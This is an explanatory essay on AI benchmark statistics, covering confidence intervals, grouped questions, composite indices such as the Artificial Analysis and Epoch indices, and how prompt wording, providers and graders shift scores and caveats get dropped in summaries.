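# How uncertainty and caveats are lost when AI evaluation results are summarised

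## What a test result rests on and how it reaches a summary

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, government institutes and independent groups run their own evaluations, and academic researchers keep publishing new ones. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems. The results matter outside the laboratory. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, relies on benchmarks in several provisions, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies.

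Few people who rely on a test result read the original report. Most see the result in a company announcement, a ranking, a government review or a newspaper. Each condenses a longer source, and the writers often cut the sentences about how far to trust the number.

Suppose Model A, a language model of the kind behind chatbots, takes a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice biology questions. It answers 168 correctly, a score of 84%.

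### What the 84% rests on

Someone made many choices about the test before model A answered any questions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a test into its parts: the exact version of the system, the settings and tools it runs with, the source of the questions, the instructions given with them (the prompt), the person or program that grades the answers, the metric, and the analysis. Changing any of these may change the 84%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four programs for running GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, and found that each used a different prompt. The default temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

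The most familiar doubt about the 84% is sampling uncertainty. The test's makers could have written a different 200 biology questions, which would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from this chance selection of questions, and it is about 2.6 percentage points for 168 right answers out of 200. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, here from about 79% to 89%. The 95% means that if many evaluators drew fresh questions and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value.

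What counts as the true value depends on what the reader wants to know. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The interval is larger for the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed items without differing significantly on the population. If an author reports only "84%", the reader can't tell which accuracy is meant.

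Method uncertainty comes from the choice of prompt, software, grader or statistical model. Adding questions doesn't remove it, because a grader that is too generous over 200 questions will be too generous over 2,000. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the effect on a safety benchmark that uses language models as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also counted these choices. Model A's score is much less affected because a multiple-choice test has an answer key and needs no judge.

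Question framing means how a question is worded and how that wording affects the answer. In a test of a language model, wording is one more choice of method, but it deserves a separate name because it also affects people. Experts asked in what year AI will reach some level may give different answers from experts asked how likely this is by 2040. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered models' prompts with typos, padding and paraphrases while keeping the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports that accuracy in *Brittlebench* fell by up to 12% and that a single alteration reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. Wording seemed to matter less in Messing's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, where it explained only 2.7% of the variance. This is probably in part because Messing compared a few clean versions of the instructions, while typos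 and padding are more disruptive.

Evidence quality is how far a study's design, independence and directness justify relying on it. If model A's developer wrote the biology questions, ran the test and marked the answers, the evidence could be weak even if the arithmetic were perfect. Directness is usually harder to establish. Much of it is a matter of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts ability with height, which anyone can measure directly. Researchers have to infer an ability from answers, and the inference can be badly wrong. Eriksson and colleagues cite the case of an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance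 dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

Elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance, also affects the score. A clumsy prompt or a tight limit on computing makes the score too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text used to measure a language model's work, so a failure at 5 million tokens would have reflected the small budget.

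### From the test run to the news

The test run can leave a nearly complete record. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote joint guidance on this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to record every input and output, the model version, the company hosting the model, the exact code and all the settings, and it calls averages "insufficient on their own". Model A's record would hold 200 questions, 200 answers and a file of settings. It cannot include results from tests nobody ran, such as the score under a different prompt.

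The results are then reported in a benchmark paper or, for a commercial model, a system card, which is the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. Its authors select a few results from the record. Careful authors might print "84% (95% interval 79–89), best of five prompts, no web access", but the four lower scores and any questions that crashed may appear only in the logs. Many authors print less than that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

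A leaderboard reduces the result to "Model A: 84.0", one line above "Model B: 82.0". The gap between them is smaller than the standard error of either score, but a ranked list can't show a tie unless its maintainers provide for one. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) lists what a reader needs to interpret such an ordering: the configuration tested, the quantity that the score estimates, the source of the correct answers, the uncertainty calculation and the rule for deciding which system is ahead. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that one benchmark may have several leaderboards, with different set-ups and scoring, and that many are not regularly updated. Some organisations also average many benchmarks into a composite index. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the assumptions behind that step, including that each benchmark measures roughly one thing.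 A reader who sees only an index value of, say, 61.3 cannot recover model A's biology score from it.

A review combines results from many such sources, and good reviewers include caveats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, warns that performance depends heavily on the specific test examples and prompt. But a general caveat like this replaces Model A's own caveats (five prompts tried, an interval ten points wide). It applies equally to strong and weak results across the field, so a reader cannot use it to tell them apart.

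An executive summary has room for perhaps one sentence on the subject, such as "Leading models now answer 84% of expert-level biology questions." The limits of the benchmark are in the body of the review, if anywhere, and many readers never get that far. A journalist working from the summary may then write that AI has mastered biology. Many results skip stages, as when a reporter works directly from a system card on the day of release.

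Uncertainty and caveats are often lost in summaries, but not always. AISI published a chart of AI progress on cyber tasks with error bars and a note that it had capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task. ITPro's news story, *AI is getting better at security*, mentioned the cap, explained that it reduced the models' success, and included AISI's warning that its tasks were now too short to find the models' limits.

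### Four ways to lose a caveat

A reader who finds no caveat beside a number cannot tell why it is missing, and the reason matters because the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody measured the uncertainty. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that measured separately how much of the variance was due to prompts, so even a better summary could not have included that figure.

In other cases the developer has the information but withholds it. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of model A and publishes only the best score. If the chance errors are independent, luck alone will put that score about 4 points above the versions' real level, and only the company knows how many it tried. Messing cites evidence that developers have done this on a live leaderboard. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a measurement was withheld or never made. The *International AI Safety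 Report 2026* combines the two possibilities when it warns that most developers do not "track or disclose" whether test questions were in a model's training data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, would help a little because it has an entry for sources of uncertainty that were deliberately left out.

A caveat can also appear in a paper's full text but not in its abstract. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and it can change results considerably. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems, found that 21.2% of the papers testing such models disclosed in the full text whether the mode was on, while 2.2% did so in the abstract. Clinicians and regulators who work from abstracts therefore often miss this detail even when the paper reports it, though in those cases they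 can find it by opening the paper.

The last way, altering the caveat, is the hardest to notice. Readers who see no caveat may look for one, but they have little reason to when something that looks like it is still there. For example, "at least 84%, with a limited budget" becomes "84%", and a finding about one model in one month becomes a finding about AI. The same audit found claims about a whole class of AI in 52.5% of abstracts, although any experiment tests particular systems.

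### Which losses matter

A summary has to leave things out, and one that reprinted all 200 questions from model A's test would be useless. Counting omissions therefore proves little. It is more useful to ask whether a missing caveat was material, meaning that a reader who knew it would have drawn a different conclusion or made a different decision.

How much a missing caveat matters depends on how the result is used and on the benchmark. Model A's interval of 79% to 89% hardly matters to a hospital comparing it with a rival that scored 50%, but matters a great deal if the rival scored 82%. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, too few to distinguish that spread from chance. Developers' published scores on that benchmark also matched independent runs, so leaving out a note about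 the prompt probably does little harm there. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, can matter more on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Changing it made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so anyone comparing two scores on that test needs to know which scaffold each one used.

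A missing caveat often makes a model look less capable than it is, though people tend to assume the opposite. AISI measures the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the models complete with 80% probability. When AISI raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A security official who read "2 hours" without the budget would have a figure about seven times too low for an attacker who can pay for 50 million tokens.

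Leaked test questions can instead inflate a score. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 on programming puzzles from a competition website. The model regularly solved easy puzzles posted before 5 September 2021 but failed every one posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. A score on the older puzzles, reported without their dates, would have made GPT-4 look like a much better programmer than it was.

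A single score can contain both errors. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every leading model that its researchers probed could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some tasks, which inflates scores. OpenAI also asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which effect is larger. OpenAI picked those 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, and the other 362 were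 not audited, so the audit does not show that most of SWE-bench Verified is broken.

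## What averaging does to error, in theory

A benchmark score averages over questions, and a composite index averages over benchmarks. Averaging shrinks some errors and leaves others unchanged. Which errors shrink depends on what the average is meant to represent, and the people who publish averages often don't specify this.

### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic formulas for language-model tests. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen stock of similar questions. The true score is the model's average over the whole stock. To find the standard error, take the variance of the scores from question to question, divide it by the number of questions n, and take the square root:

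SE = √(Var(s) / n)

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Model A's 84% on 200 questions gives 2.6 points, as before. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The variance of a model's score has two sources. Some questions are harder than others, and the model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Asking each question several times reduces only the run-to-run part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats in this example can cut it by more than two-thirds.

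Evaluators also have to average the repeats for each question before they calculate anything else. For example, *scBench* (2026), a benchmark on the analysis of single-cell genetic data, runs each of 394 tasks three times, averages the three results, and bases the interval on the 394 averages. Treating the 1,182 answers as separate could have made the interval too narrow by a factor of up to 1.7.

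Questions that come in groups cause a bigger problem. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong together. Ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's correction adds a term for this:

SE(grouped) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j within the same group, counting each pair in both orders, and s̄ is the overall average. When scores within a group rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When Miller tried this on results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same school maths problems in many languages.

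A comparison of two models needs a third formula. If both took the same questions, the luck of the draw affects them in much the same way, and part of it cancels:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Suppose model B's 82% came from the same 200 biology questions, that A got 16 right which B missed, and that B got 12 right which A missed. The other 172 questions give no evidence about which model is better. The standard error of the gap is then 2.6 points, compared with 3.8 if the models had answered separate sets of questions, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −3 to +7. Pairing narrows the interval, but not enough to show which model is better. A reader who has only the two totals can't do this calculation, because r comes from the question-by-question results. That is why Miller wants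 developers to publish the correlation alongside the scores.

An evaluator can use the same reasoning to work out in advance how small a difference a test can detect. Using plausible but invented variances, Miller finds that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference. A test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

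### When the test is small

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well this interval works on tests with few questions. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true ability they had set, and counted how often the interval contained that true value. The 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests.

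Some intervals from small tests are absurd. If a model gets every question right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width. If it gets 27 out of 30 right, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true score that would make the observed result unsurprising, given the standard error at that true score. The Bayesian interval comes from treating all true scores as equally likely and then updating on the answers, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number right and 1 + the number wrong. For 27 right out of 30, the Wilson interval is 74% to 97% and the Bayesian interval is 74% to 96%. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached the stated coverage.

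The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true abilities from the same flat distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average for a single score. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. The Wilson interval had no such advantage and also did well, so the criticism of the usual interval stands. At 100 questions, though, the criticism is fairly small, because missing the target by 2.5 percentage points matters much less than ignoring groups that triple the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual interval for tests with thousands of questions, so they and Miller disagree less than their title implies.

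### Three tests, one average

Suppose a model takes three tests. It scores 85% on 198 questions, 78% on 500 and 90% on 30. The mean is 84.3%.

The standard errors of the three scores are 2.5, 1.9 and 5.5 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their mean is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by three. That is 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points. The 30-question test has a third of the weight in the average but contributes 75% of its variance. Weighting every question equally would give 80.4%, give or take 3 points. Neither weighting is the correct one, but a reader who sees only "84.3%" won't know that someone had to choose between them.

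The ±4 covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions within the same three tests. To include uncertainty from the choice of tests, we can treat 85, 78 and 90 as three draws from a population of possible tests. Their standard deviation is 6.0 points, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 3.5. Three scores give a very poor estimate of spread, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30, the value from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The resulting interval is ±15 points, or roughly 69% to 99%.

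Both intervals are correct for the same mean. A company that cares only about these three kinds of question can use ±4. Anyone who says that the model is "about 84% good at science" is also making a claim about tests nobody ran, and needs roughly ±15. Even that is generous, because it treats the three tests as a random sample, when in practice people pick tests that are famous, cheap or not yet too easy.

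Adding more questions would barely narrow the wider interval. The variance between the three scores is about 36, and question sampling accounts for about 13 of that. With unlimited questions on the same three tests, the interval would still be about ±12. With ten tests whose scores varied as much as these three, it would be about ±4.

Comparisons between models are often less uncertain than this suggests. Suppose a rival scores 81%, 75% and 84% on the same three tests. The gaps are 4, 3 and 6 points, with a mean of 4.3 and an interval of ±3.8, even when we treat the tests as a sample. Most of the ±15 came from variation in how hard the tests were, which cancels when two models take the same tests. It doesn't cancel if each model is better at different tests.

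### Bootstrapping and multilevel models

For more complicated averages, bootstrapping can replace the formulas. A computer draws a new set of questions at random from those used, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results serves as the interval.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the uncertainty in models' average scores on VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks. They lacked the individual answers, so they simulated answers that matched the published scores. The top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%, and the interval for the difference included zero. These two models swapped places when each score was rescaled relative to the lowest and highest scores on that task. A model in sixth place overall came first when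 tasks with structured images had most of the weight.

They also warn that two 95% intervals can overlap on a chart even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. Charts are often misread for this reason, so it is safer to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

Resampling the questions within each task gives the narrower kind of interval, ±4 in the example above. One could resample the tests too, but three tests allow only ten different selections, too few for a reliable interval.

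A multilevel model handles this better. It assumes that the AI model has a different true score on each test and that these scores come from a common distribution, which it estimates together with the scores. It then moves scores from small tests towards the overall average, because they are more likely to be extreme by luck. In the example, the 90% from 30 questions would become roughly 86%.

Multilevel models need extra assumptions, which can affect the result more than they appear to. Longjohn and colleagues give a simulated case in which model B really is slightly better than model A. Bootstrapping fails to detect this, while their multilevel model correctly favours B. But its starting assumptions already gave B a typical score of 52.5% and A one of 50%, with the weight of 4,000 imaginary questions. On the one task where the models' results differed, each had answered only 200 real questions.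 Deleting that task's results barely changes the estimated gap, so the multilevel model got the right answer mostly because of its starting assumptions.

The NIST guidance on benchmark statistics uses a related method. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of questions "generalised accuracy". They tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and fitted generalised linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. The usual standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed. The ±15 interval applies the same idea to whole tests instead of questions.

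A mixed model can also show how much of the variation behind an average score comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated attempts at the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which the AI models averaged roughly 83%. One involved simple tables about penguins, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were fairly consistent when asked the same penguin question repeatedly but varied more from question to question, while the logic task showed the opposite pattern. Someone choosing a model might well care about that difference, because asking again helps only when a model's answers to the same question vary.

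### More tests or more questions

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much of the trouble comes from each source. Their subject is agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They analysed almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and a second collection as a check. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in models' relative scores that reflects lasting differences between them. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

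reliability = M / (M + MB/b + MS/a + R/t)

M is the variance between models that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds. MB is the variance from particular models suiting particular benchmarks, and MS is the equivalent for scaffolds. R is the remaining variance at the level of single tasks. The numbers of benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks are b, a and t. Adding tasks shrinks only the last term, so it can raise reliability only up to a limit.

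The reliability of a single benchmark's ranking of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings of combinations of model and scaffold were already above 0.93 on every benchmark, so a leaderboard can rank whole systems very reliably even when it ranks the models inside them poorly.

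This seems to conflict with a result about rankings. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt argued in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* that the more the tests in a suite disagree, the more easily irrelevant changes upset the overall ranking. Their argument is related to Arrow's theorem, a classic result about voting, which states that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites their paper in its work on combining several criteria.

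For example, if model A beats model B on two tests and loses on the third, A has the better average rank. Then two more models join the leaderboard, finishing below both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, where A drops from second place to fourth. A's average rank is now 2.0 and B's is 1.67, so B leads, although neither model's answers have changed. If A had beaten B on all three tests, adding models could not have reversed their order. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but then the choice of scale matters, as it did with VTAB.

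The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. A suite of nearly identical tests gives a ranking that hardly moves when a detail changes but may not hold on other kinds of test, while a varied suite gives a more fragile ranking of something closer to general ability. Hardy and colleagues found some support for this on four other benchmarks, where their adjusted estimates agreed with model rankings better than plain averages did (0.79 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

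### Trust inflation and the weakest link

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, object to averaging itself. They use "trust inflation" to mean confidence in a combined result that exceeds the reliability of the weakest evidence behind it. In their example, a system scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is 0.79, and someone who sees only that number may deploy the system without knowing it is bad at facts. Where safety is at stake, they would report the minimum, 0.41, because they consider a combined result only as reliable as its weakest part.

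The example is a good argument for publishing the separate scores, but a weaker one about confidence, because a score of 0.41 is low and not necessarily uncertain. The evaluators might have measured it on 10,000 questions. In the three-test example, the lowest score, 78%, is the best measured and the 90% is the least certain, so taking the minimum would select the score with the strongest evidence.

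Gilda and Gilda do account for the quality of evidence separately, by capping how far each type can be trusted. The cap is 0.70 for ratings by a language model, for instance, and 0.95 for controlled human evaluations. They defend the 0.70 partly by citing a finding that models' accounts of their own reasoning were only 25% to 39% faithful, but it is hard to see how 0.70 follows from that.

They also tried the minimum on real data. On HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests, the top five models by mean score and the top five by worst score had no member in common, though the two full rankings had a correlation of 0.89. On a second leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, the two top fives shared four models. Some of the lowest scores on HELM Lite were translation results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A good translation can use different words and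 score far below 1, so a BLEU of 0.26 doesn't mean 26% correct. Ranking by the minimum puts a lot of weight on whichever test has the harshest scale.

The weakest-link rule, which rates a model by its lowest score, is usually too conservative for a list of separate abilities. Suppose a model's true score is 80% on each of ten tests, with a standard error of 3 points. Its lowest observed score will average about 75% by chance alone. Each additional test can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a developer could protect a model's rating by running fewer tests.

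Gilda and Gilda anticipate the objection by presenting the minimum as one end of a range of methods, controlled by a "pessimism parameter" that is 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 0 for the maximum. They ask only that evaluators declare which value they used. Declaring it is a good idea, but the parameter alone doesn't identify the method. The mean, the median and the midpoint between the best and worst scores all have a pessimism of 0.5, but for Gilda and Gilda's own four numbers they give 0.79, 0.90 and 0.68 respectively.

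For a real chain, the minimum isn't conservative enough. If a test works only when three stages all work, three stages that each succeed 90% of the time, independently, succeed together 73% of the time. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, builds a model of agent tests on this idea:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ that of the simulated users or surroundings, and V₃ that of the grading. With losses of 30%, 20% and 25% at the three stages, 42% of the valid signal remains.

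The direction of the argument is right, but the inequality doesn't always hold. Suppose each loss is the share of tasks on which that stage fails. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 70% of the tasks survive, the same share as at the weakest stage alone. If they never overlap, only 25% survive. The 42% figure assumes the failures are independent, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and warns that using one company's models at every stage may make matters worse than the formula implies.

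The inputs are also a problem. In practice V₁ comes from published failure rates, V₂ from a calibration error and V₃ from a coefficient of agreement between graders, and there is no obvious reason multiplying them should give a share of anything. For the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the V₁ of 0.62 comes from airline tasks, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. V₃ was unavailable for all five benchmark configurations that Caban examined, mostly because a fixed rule does the grading and there is no second grader to compare it with. Caban therefore rightly declines to calculate any totals. The model is useful as a list of places to look for errors, but it is not yet a sound basis for marking down a score.

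### Two composite indices

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights within the categories, and these have little to do with the number of questions. HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, counts for 10% of the index, the same as a set of 40 problems that require code, formulas or numbers.

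Artificial Analysis runs the 40 problems five times, which reduces run-to-run noise but doesn't add new problems. If the problems' difficulty were spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the standard error after five runs would be about 5.4 points. At a weight of 10%, that alone would add about ±1 point of uncertainty to the index. An interval based only on repeated runs would miss most of that uncertainty.

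The weights matter more than this. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three shared the rest equally, the total would be 31. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases their weights on how often each capability comes up in the field's real tasks. That is a sensible approach, so the equal weights in the main index are one option among many, and an error bar around 26.0 would not reflect that choice.

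The Epoch Capabilities Index instead gives each AI model one capability level and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Models can therefore share a scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Epoch AI publishes a low and a high value beside each model's index score. These mark a 90% interval, according to Vyas's personal page comparing such indices, *LLM Benchmark Results*. On its charts of individual benchmarks, Epoch AI draws bars of one standard error either side of the score, which is roughly a 68% interval. Someone who reads those bars as 95% intervals will think the results are about twice as precise as they are.

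One of Vyas's own composites averages the Epoch index with three others, and gives the Epoch index less weight for models whose Epoch interval is wide. The uncertainty then changes the score instead of appearing next to it, and two models in the same column may have been scored with different weights.

Neither index's interval can account for the uncertainty in going from benchmark scores to performance on real work. For example, two models could tie on an index, but a research group that gives both of them ten tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand might find one model 15 points ahead on average.

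This wouldn't make the index wrong about benchmarks. The leading model might be better at work in general, or only at the kind of work this group does. The 15-point gap would also need its own interval. If the gap varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 29 points. The lead on this group's kind of work would then probably be real, but it could be small or large.

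## Repeat tests with one condition changed

The standard formulas for uncertainty account for chance in the choice of questions and in repeated answers. They don't measure how much a score would change if the evaluator had bought access to the model from another company or moved a line break in the prompt. To find out, someone has to rerun the test with one thing changed.

Epoch AI repeated GPQA Diamond tests on several open models, changing only the provider, which is the company that hosts the model and sells access to it. Open models can have many providers because their developers publish the model files. Averaged over four runs, every model's score varied with the provider, and some models' scores varied more than others. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the usual 95% interval for a score of 80% is about ±6 points, but that interval doesn't account for the choice of provider.

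Most of the causes Epoch AI found have little to do with the model's knowledge. Some providers refused requests because they were receiving too many, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Several cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to work through some GPQA questions, and a few providers didn't allow that many. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, so a provider that lost half of a model's answers would turn a score of 80% into about 40%, far outside that interval. Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone for the scores it publishes, so this comparison of providers is closer to what a careless evaluator would report.

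One fault produced no error message. Users of gpt-oss can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but the setting never reached Amazon's Bedrock service when requests came through the reseller OpenRouter. All three levels therefore scored the same, and an evaluator who used that route might have concluded that extra reasoning was useless. Providers also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because evaluators most want to test a model in the week it comes out.

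Scores also depend on the software that sends requests to the model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. OpenAI reported a difference of at most 3% for a similar change on SWE-bench Verified. Sometimes part of a test isn't run. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 67% to 71% on the full set.

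### Prompts, answer order and graders

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts: capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label such as "Answer", and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random layouts and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's Llama-2-13B, was 76 points.

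They assumed 1,000 test items per task, which gives a usual interval of about ±3 points, or 6 points wide. Centred on a middling layout, that interval would have covered most of the median gap, but less than half of the gap on the fifth of tasks where every Llama-2 set-up had a gap of at least 15 points.

Changing the layout has a more worrying effect on comparisons between models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 led by at least 2 points, there was a 14% chance that another layout would put the other ahead by at least 2 points. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Two careful teams using different layouts could therefore have published opposite conclusions, each supported by a significance test.

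In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead, testing 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrases. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found a pair of paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. That figure probably overstates the problem, because about 200 paraphrases per task give nearly 20,000 possible pairs, and each score was based on only 100 items, which gives an interval of about ±10 points. Their significance test is better evidence because it uses all the paraphrases at once. It found real differences between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks.

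*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU. Shuffling the answer options on three subjects, about 300 questions in all, lowered Yi-6b's score by 8.3 points and moved it from third place to ninth. But nine of the 11 changes in score were no larger than the usual error bar of about ±5.5 points, and the top two models kept their places. The full benchmark has 14,042 questions, which brings the usual error bar under ±1 point. Some small changes still moved models by up to eight places on the full benchmark, such as replacing A, B, C and D with rare symbols or scoring the options differently. Other changes had little effect on the order.

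Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, then examined whether the scoring method caused the variation between prompts. In many of the older tests, evaluators compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, or searched its text for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could be marked wrong. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and used a second language model to compare each written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma-2 across templates fell from 28 points under the old scoring, far larger than any usual error bar, to 0.5 points under the new scoring.

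Rankings also became steadier across templates. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was already 0.96 under the old scoring, because that grader could recognise two forms of the same expression as equivalent. A good rule-based grader can therefore keep rankings as steady as a language model does.

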